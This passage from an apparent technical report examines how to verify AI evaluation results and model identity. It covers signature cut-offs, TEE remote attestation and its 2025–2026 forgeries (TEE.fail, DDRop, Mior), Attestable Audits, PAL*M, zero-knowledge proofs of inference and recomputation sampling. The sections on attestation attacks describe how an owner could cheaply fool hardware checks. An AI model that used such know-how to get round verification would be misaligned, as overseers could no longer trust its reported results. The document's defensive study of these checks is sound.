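Once the hospital stops accepting an old algorithm, it rejects genuine records that use it along with forged ones. Corvane can check each of its current records against its files and sign it again with a new key. This fails if Corvane has gone out of business, or if somebody has tampered with the files, as happened at DigiNotar.

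The hospital could instead keep accepting old signatures but refuse new ones. Bootlin describes a similar rule in NIST's plans, apparently from an earlier draft, that would let organisations verify old signatures after they had to stop making new ones. But a forger could backdate a record, as WoSign backdated certificates, so a signature made with a broken algorithm is useful only if separate evidence shows that the record existed before anyone could forge the signature.

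A public log can supply that evidence, even if the log operator's own signature algorithm has also been broken. The root of a log's Merkle tree depends on a hash function, and D'Onghia and Lioy explain that quantum computers threaten hash functions much less than today's signatures. If several independent parties saved the log's root in November 2026, the operator can sign that root again with a post-quantum key, and this one signature protects every record under the root. A forger with Corvane's old key could not add a record under the saved root without also breaking the hash function.

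Sigstore users' private keys no longer exist, but the matching public keys remain in the log, and an attacker with a good enough method could calculate the private keys from them. The attacker would still have to make a new signature appear to date from the ten minutes when the original certificate was valid, so the main defence would be the log's record of the time.

All of this requires a cut-off date after which an old signature no longer counts, and nobody outside a small group has the information to choose one well. Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld the dates of their discoveries. The IETF draft points out that whoever first builds a quantum computer able to break today's signatures may keep it secret, and the same is true of whoever finds a mathematical shortcut. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information could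 answer. There is no public evidence that anyone has forged a signature this way. Saving copies of log roots takes almost no resources, and a copy saved today will support an earlier cut-off than one saved next year.

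## Hardware attestation and the forgeries of 2025

Every number in Corvane's record passes through Corvane's staff or its signing software, and either can get it wrong. Hardware can reduce this dependence. Some processors can sign a report of the software they have loaded, which someone elsewhere can request and check. This is called remote attestation.

The software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. Cloud companies sell TEEs under the name "confidential computing". According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, people have used TEEs to train proprietary AI models, protect encrypted chats and make confidential cryptocurrency transactions.

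### How remote attestation works

Suppose Larkfield-3 runs in a TEE, and the hospital wants to confirm this before it sends any patients' questions:

1. The hospital's software sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
2. The processor has already computed a digest of the software it loaded when the TEE started. This digest is called the measurement.
3. The processor puts the measurement, the random number, its firmware version and certain settings into a report. It signs the report with a key that is supposed to stay inside the machine.
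4. A verifier, which can be the hospital's own software or a separate service, checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates to the chip maker's root.
5. The verifier checks that the random number is the right one and compares the measurement with a list of approved values.
6. The hospital applies its own policy to the result, and either sends the questions or refuses.

The random number stops the server from reusing an old report. If Larkfield replaced the software yesterday, last week's report would still have a valid signature, but it would contain the wrong number.

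Some hardware measures software in stages. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in many business computers, keeps a running value *M* and updates it before each new program starts:

*M*(new) = *H*(*M*(old) ‖ digest of the next program)

If the firmware, operating system and test program load in that order, the final value depends on all three. A change to the firmware alters every later value, even if the other two programs are unchanged. A malicious program that loads last cannot restore the expected value, because it would have to find an input that hashes to it.

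The verifier still needs to know which value to expect. TPMs reached millions of machines, but nobody built a system for distributing and updating the correct values at scale, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. A TPM could therefore show what software a machine had started, but not whether that software was trustworthy. The blog also cites a December 2025 survey in which 84% of organisations called checking attestations their biggest difficulty with confidential computing.

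Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a software digest means little until somebody connects it to an audit or to published code, and that a verifier affects security only if it can withhold something when a check fails. The hospital, for example, can withhold its patients' questions.

All this depends on the hardware signing only true measurements. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a verifier that can handle reports from many kinds of hardware. The paper explicitly assumes that nobody can manipulate a TEE into signing a false measurement. Researchers had already disproved that assumption for several major products.

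### Intel, AMD and Nvidia

Intel's first widely used TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), appeared in 2015 and protects part of a program. Intel designed it for desktop computers, largely to stop owners from copying films and other protected content. Cloud companies later adopted it for servers, where possible attackers include the cloud company itself and other customers using the same processor.

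Two newer products, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. They encrypt its memory and are meant to keep out even the hypervisor, the software that manages the server's virtual machines. They suit AI better than SGX because a company can run its existing software with few changes.

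Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia added confidential computing to its H100 GPU in 2023. The GPU can prove its identity and which firmware it is running, but a program on the CPU loads the model, sends it questions and collects the answers. The hospital therefore needs a protected virtual machine on the CPU to check the GPU and set up an encrypted connection to it. If the CPU's report is false, a genuine GPU report does not prove that the hospital's data is protected.

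Nvidia's published design for AI data centres keeps a model's weights encrypted until attestation succeeds. Larkfield could use this design to run its model on another company's computers, but a forged attestation report might cause Larkfield's software to release the weights to a thief.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In September and October 2025, academic researchers disclosed three attacks on these products. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of computer memory.

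| Attack | Products affected | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What an attacker could falsify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on DDR4 servers | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Reports from genuine SGX hardware |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers | Brief physical access to the motherboard | About $50 | Attestation of protected workloads |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 servers; Nvidia's confidential GPUs through the CPU | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | CPU reports, and the claim that an AI workload runs under GPU protection |

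Researchers at KU Leuven developed Battering RAM, which the university said cost under 50 euros. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the other two attacks. TEE.fail mattered most for AI because it worked on newer servers, and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the team as saying that it also broke GPU attestation.

The forgeries passed real checks. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, WireTap took under 45 minutes. Its team used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on TEEs, and received a secret meant only for trusted machines. TEE.fail took about 15 minutes. Its team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification process gave it the highest status, "UpToDate".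 A hospital that checked only the signature and this status would have accepted the report. Checking the measurements too would have exposed this forgery, but the forger could have copied the expected values.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers obtained some of their signing keys from fully updated machines. Outsiders could not have identified these machines as unsafe by checking their software versions.

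### The chip makers' position

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the attack affected several generations of its server processors, but repeated its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also considered them out of scope and announced no plans for a fix.

This position is reasonable for some customers. When a hospital rents a server from a large cloud company, guards, cameras and locked rooms protect the machine. An attacker would have to enter the building, install equipment on the right machine and leave without anyone reporting it. Chip makers also have to make memory encryption fast enough for large servers, which limits how much protection they can add.

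But customers often buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the company that owns the server. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) point out in *DDRop* that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. They list technicians, contractors, tampering during delivery and legal orders as possible routes to physical access.

Hardware attestation is weakest when the company making the claim also owns the data centre, because Intel's and AMD's guarantees then exclude the party most likely to cheat. If Larkfield runs the evaluation on its own servers, it has physical access to them, as much time as it needs and a financial reason to prefer a good score. A dishonest AI company could easily carry out an attack that costs $1,000 and takes 15 minutes.

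### New forgeries in 2026

The researchers' equipment has become cheaper and less conspicuous. De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed DDRop in September 2026. It affects Intel TDX, newer versions of SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers. The parts cost $159 when the team bought enough for ten devices, excluding labour and development. The attacker must control the server's software and needs one short visit to the machine, but can do the rest remotely.

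In the DDRop attack on Intel TDX, researchers made a virtual machine they controlled look like a trusted one. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. The attack didn't require stealing a signing key, so there is no stolen key to revoke. It is also the first to corrupt an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading data from it, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

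Another attack, Mior, does not require anyone to open the server. XCA's *Mior* (2026), written by the team that found the attack, describes it as software-only and able to produce valid reports for false claims about AMD SEV-SNP machines. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer), and the server must have a suitable device, such as a graphics card. An AI company has all of this on its own servers. The team demonstrated Mior on one recent AMD processor and believes two earlier generations may be vulnerable, but did not test them.

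AMD responded to Mior very differently than to TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a malicious BIOS. AMD listed new security firmware dated 12 August and planned to give server makers a further update in December, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Operators then have to get the update from their server's maker, so many machines will probably remain exposed into 2027. Relying parties also have to reject unpatched machines, which they have not always done. After a set of SGX flaws in 2022, vulnerable machines kept their "trusted" status for months.

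SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a separate problem, found by researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker could divert the customer's connection to the TEE, so that the customer verifies a genuine server but sends the data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected products included the system that Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. The hospital could therefore receive a genuine report about Larkfield-3 while another machine answers its patients.

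### Controlling where the hardware sits

Until chip makers redesign memory encryption, the most practical defence is to limit physical access to the machines. The WireTap paper recommends that networks require further permission instead of admitting any machine with a valid report. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response either already had such controls or added them.

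However, a chip's report normally doesn't show who owns the building, because it certifies which code is running but not where (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Proof of Cloud*, proposes combining the CPU's report with evidence from a TPM in the same machine, so that a relying party can confirm that both come from a known cloud provider's server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly has an organisation vouch for its machines.

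Cloud providers differ in how much of this they already offer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares the main ones:

- Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines had no signed statement that they ran in a Google data centre. The engineer could start the same published firmware in a basement and get an equivalent Intel report.
- Microsoft Azure supplies such a statement, but its TDX measurement covers Microsoft's own layer of software. Customers learn about their own software through a virtual TPM that this layer manages.
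- Amazon's Nitro system combines the statement and the measurement in one document. It does not encrypt memory in the way that Intel's and AMD's products do, and customers have to trust Amazon.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is a published standard that lets any data centre operator sign for particular processors. Intel had not released the tools for it when the engineer wrote the essay in 2026. A separate industry group was sending people to check machines, which helps when an operator will not sign but would be hard to do for thousands of servers.

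*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) combines both kinds of protection for AI model weights. It requires AI chips to prove their identity and configuration, and restricts who may enter the facility without an escort. These measures should make theft by outsiders harder, but they do less to stop the owner from falsifying a result, since the owner decides who gets in. If Larkfield signs a statement that its servers are in its own secure building, the hospital learns only that Larkfield could tamper with them. Corvane would do better to run the test in a data centre that neither it nor Larkfield controls.

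### Sealed enclosures

Another approach is to build hardware that resists tampering by its owner. Banks have used such devices for decades. The IBM 4758, which went on sale in the late 1990s, could run ordinary programs inside a sealed case and erased its keys if somebody opened or drilled into the case.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that signs claims about the chip's work. If sensors detected tampering, the device would erase its signing keys and could also disable the chip permanently. The device could instead derive its key from physical measurements of the enclosure, so that opening the enclosure would change the measurements and destroy the key without any battery-powered alarm.

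AI chips are harder to seal than banking hardware because they produce a lot of heat, a problem that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says engineers would have to solve. It also considers a less demanding enclosure that shows signs of tampering but doesn't respond to it, which could work if inspectors visit and misuse doesn't need to be stopped immediately. An owner would struggle to tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

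That last argument suits rules about how much computing power a company uses, but it is less reassuring here because somebody who wants to forge an evaluation may need only one compromised machine. The seals would have to protect every machine whose signature the hospital accepts, and inspectors would have to find the one that somebody had opened. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that inspections can be only so thorough, and prefers hardware that prevents tampering.

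Chip makers have begun to add some physical protection. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported in November that AMD was protecting the back of its silicon. This appears to concern its Versal line of reprogrammable chips, not the server processors that run SEV-SNP. It would protect the chip itself, whereas the 2025 attacks targeted the memory outside it.

### Signatures from more than one chip maker

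A relying party can also demand evidence from two chip makers, as Apple does for the most sensitive software in its Google-hosted system. This protects against a single company's stolen root key or secret flaw, and reduces the harm if one chip maker cooperates with an attacker.

Suppose each vendor's hardware has a 5% chance of producing a false report. If the failures are independent, the chance that both reports are false is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD. If Larkfield owns both machines and has the equipment to compromise one, it can probably compromise the other, so the chance of two false reports may be close to 5%. Evidence from two vendors is more useful when the machines also belong to different operators.

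Corvane could also run the same test on two operators' machines and compare the results. If one operator faked its result, an honest result from the other would reveal the discrepancy. But language models can give slightly different answers on different hardware, so Corvane would have to decide how large a difference was suspicious. Larkfield might object because each additional operator that holds its weights gives thieves another place to steal them from.

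The big chip makers are hard to do without, as Comodo was in 2011. A hospital that rejected both Intel and AMD would have few servers left to choose from. The chip makers decide which attacks are in scope, issue the certificates and publish the list of safe versions. The Ritual engineer suspects they also keep copies of the root keys for the processors they ship, which a government could then demand, but calls this speculative.

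Customers can at least avoid relying on one cloud provider to design the chip, own the building that houses it and verify the attestation report. Intel sells a verification service that is independent of the cloud provider, but a customer using Intel chips would then depend on Intel for both the hardware and the verification.

### Withdrawing exposed keys

If a chip maker learns that somebody has copied a machine's signing key, it can revoke the key's certificate, and relying parties can reject later reports from that machine. Intel's planned ownership endorsements would help with recovery, because resetting the processor to its factory state gives it a new identity. An endorsement of the old identity would no longer match, and a forger with the old key would fail the check.

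This works only if somebody knows about the theft. A thief who copied a key during a short visit could take the equipment away and use the key elsewhere, and the owner might never notice. Regular resets would limit how long a stolen key stays useful, much as short certificate lifetimes do. They would not stop an owner who could copy the new key after each reset, or help against DDRop or Mior, where the real hardware signs the false report.

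*TEE Anchor* explains that fixing the underlying weakness requires changes to the encryption circuits inside the processor, so a software update cannot fix it. An expiry date on Corvane's record would limit reliance on an old report, but a new report from the same server would have the same weakness. The hospital would need a policy on which processors it accepts, and might have to stop accepting some that still work well for everything else.

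### A certificate authority that runs on attested hardware

Despite these attacks, hardware attestation could make some existing institutions easier to check. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA That Produces Evidence, Not Promises* describes a CA that supplies evidence with every certificate. The CA's rules are part of the measured software, so anyone who receives a certificate can check which version of the rules applied to it without relying on a yearly audit.

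The CA divides its work between two programs in separate TEEs. One checks the applicant and applies the rules. The other independently checks as much of the evidence as it can, then requests a signature. Each program verifies the other's measurement before they communicate. The CA's private key stays in a hardware security module or a similar service, which signs only when the second program's measurement matches a published one.

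A new attestation accompanies each signature. This is stronger than checking the software only when the server starts, because an intruder might break in hours later. The CA also enters the certificate in a public log with independent witnesses before releasing it. The customer receives the certificate with the attestations, a digest of the rules and proof of the log entry.

If an intruder with administrator rights, like the one at DigiNotar, replaced the signing program, the security module would not work with the replacement. The evidence would also help catch mistakes like Fina's, since employees could not skip a required check without changing the measured software.

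The system ran only in preproduction on Amazon's and Google's clouds when the blog described it, and it had a significant gap. For ordinary website certificates, the second program had to rely on the first to confirm that the applicant controlled the domain. An intruder who took over the first program could therefore still obtain a certificate for someone else's website. The blog suggests closing this gap with signed observations from several independent checkers.

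The design supports several types of TEE, so a CA does not have to depend on one chip maker. But the two it uses on Google's cloud, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, both have known weaknesses against somebody with physical access. A CA that rents its servers would find these weaknesses hard to exploit, which makes its evidence more convincing. If the CA moved the same software to its own building, customers would again have to trust it not to tamper with the machines.

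## Designs for verifiable AI evaluations, 2025 and 2026

When the hospital reads Corvane's record, it has to trust that somebody ran the test on Larkfield-3 and copied the score correctly, and that the model answering patients today is the one that was tested. Since 2025, researchers have built systems in which a computer produces the evidence for one or both of these claims. Some depend on TEEs. Others use cryptographic proofs or repeat part of the work elsewhere, so the hospital depends less on chip makers.

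### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed Attestable Audits for companies that do not trust each other. Larkfield does not want to give Corvane its weights, which were expensive to train and are easy to copy. Corvane does not want to give Larkfield its 1,200 requests, because Larkfield could train the model to pass. Corvane first shows the test code and requests to a regulator, and nobody else sees them. Both companies then send their encrypted files to a TEE on somebody else's servers, which runs the test and releases only an overall result.

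At the start of every step, the TEE boots from a published software image and generates a new key pair. The hardware signs a report that contains the image's measurement and the new public key. Larkfield and Corvane check this report, then encrypt their files so that only this TEE can read them. The TEE has no permanent storage, so it keeps nothing after it shuts down.

| Step | What the TEE hashes | What the hardware signs | What the TEE publishes |
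|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the model (optional) | The original model and a compressed copy | Both digests | The signed link between the two |
| Run the audit | The model; the test code and questions together | Both digests and the score | The score and the signed statement, in a public log |
| Answer a user | The model | The model's digest, the question, the answer and the audit score | Its start-up report, which includes the earlier statements |

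The preparation step compresses the model because TEEs often have too little memory for the full-size version. The TEE does this itself, so outsiders can be sure that the copy came from the original. Larkfield may then serve the original to customers and cite the audit of the copy as an approximation. This is a weak point in the design, because the hospital would be using a model that the audit never tested.

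Before users ask questions, a new TEE downloads the earlier statements from the log. It computes the digest of the model that Larkfield loads, and shuts down if the digest is wrong. The hospital then receives each answer with a signed statement that links the answer to the question, the model and the 97%. If an answer recommended a dangerous dose, the hospital could prove to a regulator that it came from the audited model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a statement in court after an accident. But the statement contains the patient's question, so the hospital would have to protect it like any other medical record.

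The paper leaves some details to implementers, including how to replace keys and how to prevent the reuse of old messages. For the audit step, the text describes a signed statement that covers the score, but the pseudocode signs only the digests of the model and the test, and publishes the score separately. Following the pseudocode exactly would leave the score unsigned, although it is the number the hospital cares about most. Adding the score to the signed data solves the problem.

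The signed statement contains no names either, so it shows only that some model got 97% on some test. Larkfield has to confirm separately which digest belongs to Larkfield-3, and Corvane has to confirm which digest belongs to version 2.1 of its test.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro system, where a TEE is called an enclave. They used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), articles to summarise (XSum), and messages that might provoke toxic replies (ToxicChat). For comparison, they ran the compressed model on ordinary processors without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on an Nvidia GPU. Speed and price in the table refer to tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which average about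 four characters in English.

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

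By the paper's own prices, the prototype costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference (running a model to get answers), at $5.80 compared with $0.12. The paper instead gives 21.7 times, which is the cost of using an ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61 divided by $0.12). It separately states that the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor. The hourly price also supports the higher figure, since generating 100,000 tokens at 1.84 tokens per second takes about 15 hours, which at $0.38 an hour comes to roughly $5.70.

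Running the test in the enclave costs 48 times as much as on the GPU, but Corvane can afford it because the GPU cost is very small and the test runs only once. If the model's 1,200 replies averaged 200 tokens, the enclave would take about 36 hours and cost $14, while the GPU would take 20 minutes and cost 29 cents. The wait is inconvenient, but the more serious limitation is that this approach only suits small models.

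The enclave itself did not noticeably change the MMLU score. With 500 questions, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, so the three results for the compressed model are consistent with one another. The GPU scored 7.5 points higher than the enclave, a gap that chance alone would not easily explain. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to the GPU run's higher precision and larger context size (the amount of text the model can consider at once). They found almost no difference in toxicity, but 12 toxic replies in the enclave and 13 on the GPU are too few to show that compression leaves safety unchanged.

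They expect that GPUs with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times. They also suggest running the audit on hardware from several vendors, although a single broken TEE could then leak Larkfield's weights or Corvane's questions.

### PAL\*M

In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) moved this kind of attestation to a GPU. Their system runs in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, with an Nvidia H100 attached in confidential mode. For an evaluation, the signed report includes digests of the model, its tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the test data and the score. It also includes the GPU's own attestation, and a value that whoever requested the test supplies so that an old report cannot pass for a new one.

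The system covers more stages of a model's life cycle than Attestable Audits. It can sign statements about how developers processed data and trained, fine-tuned or compressed a model, and a relying party can link these statements into a chain. If the hospital fine-tuned Larkfield-3 on its patient letters, it could prove which original model and data produced the new one, though it would still have to commission a new test.

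Large datasets present a problem because they do not fit in the TEE's protected memory. The program has to read records from an ordinary disk, often in random order, and someone who controls the machine could change a record between the time the TEE hashes it and the time it uses it. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record as the program reads it. They combine the results by multiplication, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number *q*:

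dataset digest = *h*(record 1 ‖ 1) × *h*(record 2 ‖ 2) × … × *h*(record *n* ‖ *n*) mod *q*

Here *h* turns a record into a large number. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the records can be read in random order without affecting the digest. Swapping the positions of two records does change the digest, because each record is hashed together with its position.

This takes about 2.3 milliseconds per record. The delay is negligible when the model needs two seconds to translate a sentence, but it matters more on MMLU, where each record takes only about 30 to 40 milliseconds. According to the abstract, common operations have an overhead of less than 11%, but the tables show up to 11.4% for a chat of 50 prompts with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The tables also calculate overhead as a share of the new total time instead of the original time. The chat took 256 seconds instead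 of 227, an increase of 12.8% over the original time.

The difference is much larger for a single prompt. The table gives an overhead of 66%, but the time roughly tripled, from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. Most of the added time was spent hashing the model's 15 gigabytes of weights. In the longer chat, the system hashed them once for all 50 prompts, and a commercial service would presumably do the same. These figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself, because the comparison runs also used TDX.

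The largest model that Chantasantitam and colleagues tested had 8 billion parameters, and their design assumes that the weights fit in one GPU's memory. They used an automated tool to verify that nobody could forge or replay a report under assumptions that exclude physical attacks on the memory connection, the method used in TEE.fail. The verification therefore gives little assurance if Larkfield runs the test on its own servers. They also focus more on integrity than secrecy. In their protocol, the host machine saves the inputs to disk before the TEE reads them, so Corvane would need to encrypt its questions first, as in Attestable Audits.

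### Confidential computing on newer GPUs

Large models run on several GPUs at once, and confidential computing has to encrypt the traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much this slows a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice on the same machine, with protection on and off:

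- A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight.
- A smaller model on one GPU lost less than 1%, with well-configured software.
- Some workloads lost 30% to 40%, mostly with standard software that had not been adapted.
- Training on eight GPUs lost 10% to 13%.

The calculations ran at almost full speed. Most of the delay came from communication, because the processor has to send each instruction to the GPU through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In an artificial test with 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.41 times as long with protection as without it. When the software sent the instructions in one bundle, the ratio fell to 1.04.

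Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that confidential computing is fast, but their paired method is sound and they also report the bad results. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on Nvidia's older H200. Its protected version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a throughput overhead of 63% when handling one request at a time and 35% when handling 64 at once. The paper calls its own system's overhead negligible, but measures it against a machine that already uses confidential computing. Differences in hardware and software could explain the gap between the two studies. Asad and Grunseid attribute most large penalties to software settings, which is plausible, but neither study tested this on the other's system.

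Corvane could accept either figure for a one-off evaluation. Larkfield would care more, because it would have to serve every customer this way for the hospital to verify each answer.

Model size is still a limit. Asad and Grunseid measured models of up to 397 billion parameters, all on one server. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research workshop by its co-host FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, describes current confidential computing as generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, so such a model would need more than one server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. They also did not test whether the protection works or measure how long attestation takes.

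### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital does not need to trust the provider's chips. Larkfield publishes a commitment to its weights, which, like a digest, binds it to those weights without revealing them. With each answer, Larkfield supplies a proof that weights matching the commitment produce that answer to the hospital's question. The hospital's software checks the proof, and the hospital learns nothing else about the weights.

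The hospital cannot afford to repeat the model's work, so checking has to be much easier than computing. A simple example shows how this is possible. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Suppose Larkfield claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Multiplying them again in the ordinary way takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, individual multiplications. But the hospital can choose a random column of 4,096 numbers, *r*, and check whether

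*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

This takes 3 × 4,096², or about 50 million, multiplications. If the hospital works with remainders after division by a large prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes the check with probability at most 1/*p*.

The hospital would have to see all three matrices to do this, so practical systems need additional mathematics to keep the weights secret and to handle operations other than multiplication. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that does both. The hospital also doesn't need to send random numbers, because the prover gets them by hashing its own earlier messages and so cannot freely choose convenient ones. The proofs are of constant size. The paper applies the system to ZK-DeepSeek, a version of the DeepSeek language model converted so that the system can prove its computations. As with compression, a test score for one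 version may not apply to the other.

Earlier systems were limited to much smaller models. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS*, proved test results for several kinds of model, the most advanced being small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They also proposed a way to challenge a provider to show that an answer came from the tested weights. This saves work because the provider needs to prove only the challenged answers.

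The largest demonstration so far is FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced in November. Anthropic developed it with researchers from two universities, EPFL and MIT, and the cryptography company StarkWare. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports how it performed on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters:

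| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Overhead per GPU compared with an ordinary service | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

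One GPU is enough because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and the software loads the weights in sections. Corvane could realistically use a system like this for its test. If each of the 1,200 requests involved 1,024 tokens, one H100 would produce all the proofs in about three hours, and they would take up 22.5 gigabytes. A computer with 24 threads could check them in less than 20 minutes if each thread worked on a separate proof.

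Proving every answer to every customer would take 72 times the normal amount of hardware, which would be far too expensive. Larkfield could instead prove a random sample of answers, or any answer the hospital later disputed. The hospital would also need to insist on the same commitment Corvane used, because a valid proof about a different model would not help.

The hospital would now depend on the proof system's mathematics and the program that checks the proofs. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a tool for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to prove that their protocol accepts only true statements. They wrote one checking program in Lean and a faster one in C++, and both gave the same result on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all match, so experts still have to compare them by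 hand. The program that produces the proofs is not formally verified. A mistake in it should not let a false proof through, since a sound checker would reject it, but could perhaps reveal something about the weights.

FlashProve proves that a model gave an answer, but someone still has to judge whether each of the 1,200 replies is a refusal. If Corvane published the replies, anyone could check its scoring, but the questions would no longer be secret. To keep the questions secret, Corvane would have to prove the scoring too, or let a regulator inspect it.

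Proofs about training are further from practical use. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes for one training step of VGG11, an old image-recognition network.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to run the model again and compare the results. Larkfield would record its customers' questions and answers, and an independent checker with a copy of the weights would choose some of the questions at random and recompute the answers. Confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs add work to every answer they cover, whereas recomputing 1% of answers adds about 1% to the total computation.

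The chance of catching a dishonest provider depends on how often it cheats. If Larkfield used a cheaper model for a fraction *f* of its answers, and the checker could always recognise such an answer, a random sample of *k* answers would include at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If Larkfield cheated on 5% of answers, a random sample of 60 answers would catch it about 95% of the time. If it cheated on only 0.1%, the checker would need about 3,000 answers for the same chance of catching it. Random checks are therefore good at finding a company that cuts costs across its whole service, but they could easily miss one that treats a single customer differently. To detect that, the hospital would need its own answers in the sample.

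Recomputation also depends on an accurate record. Larkfield should have to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the checker will choose. Otherwise, it could prepare correct versions of only those answers. Participants at the AViD workshop discussed how to record a model's inputs and outputs securely and completely for this purpose.

An honest provider's answers may not match exactly either. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits but perform billions of additions, and the order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests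 they are handling at once.

These differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token a language model outputs when two are almost equally likely. The model generates text one token at a time, so everything after that token may change too. Mixture-of-experts models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, are especially sensitive because they send each token through only some parts of the network, and a small rounding difference can change which parts.

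A checker can feed the recorded answer back into the model and see whether each token was a likely choice at that point. One different token then doesn't affect the rest of the comparison, as it would if the checker compared whole answers. But the checker has to tolerate some differences, and a dishonest provider could try to stay within the tolerance, for example by using a lightly compressed copy of the model. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg, one of the developers of FlashProve, presented a prototype that handles non-identical results.

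Recomputation works for a model of any size if the checker has enough hardware to run it. Larkfield would have to share its weights with the checker or keep them in a TEE that both sides accept. Using a TEE would bring back some of the dependence on chip makers.

### Testing a service from outside

If Larkfield gives the hospital no help, the hospital could send questions to the service and use statistics to judge whether the right model is answering. Someone with a trusted copy of the model asks that copy the same questions many times and compares the two sets of answers. Answers vary because models choose tokens partly at random, so the tester has to calculate whether the sets differ more than they normally would by chance.

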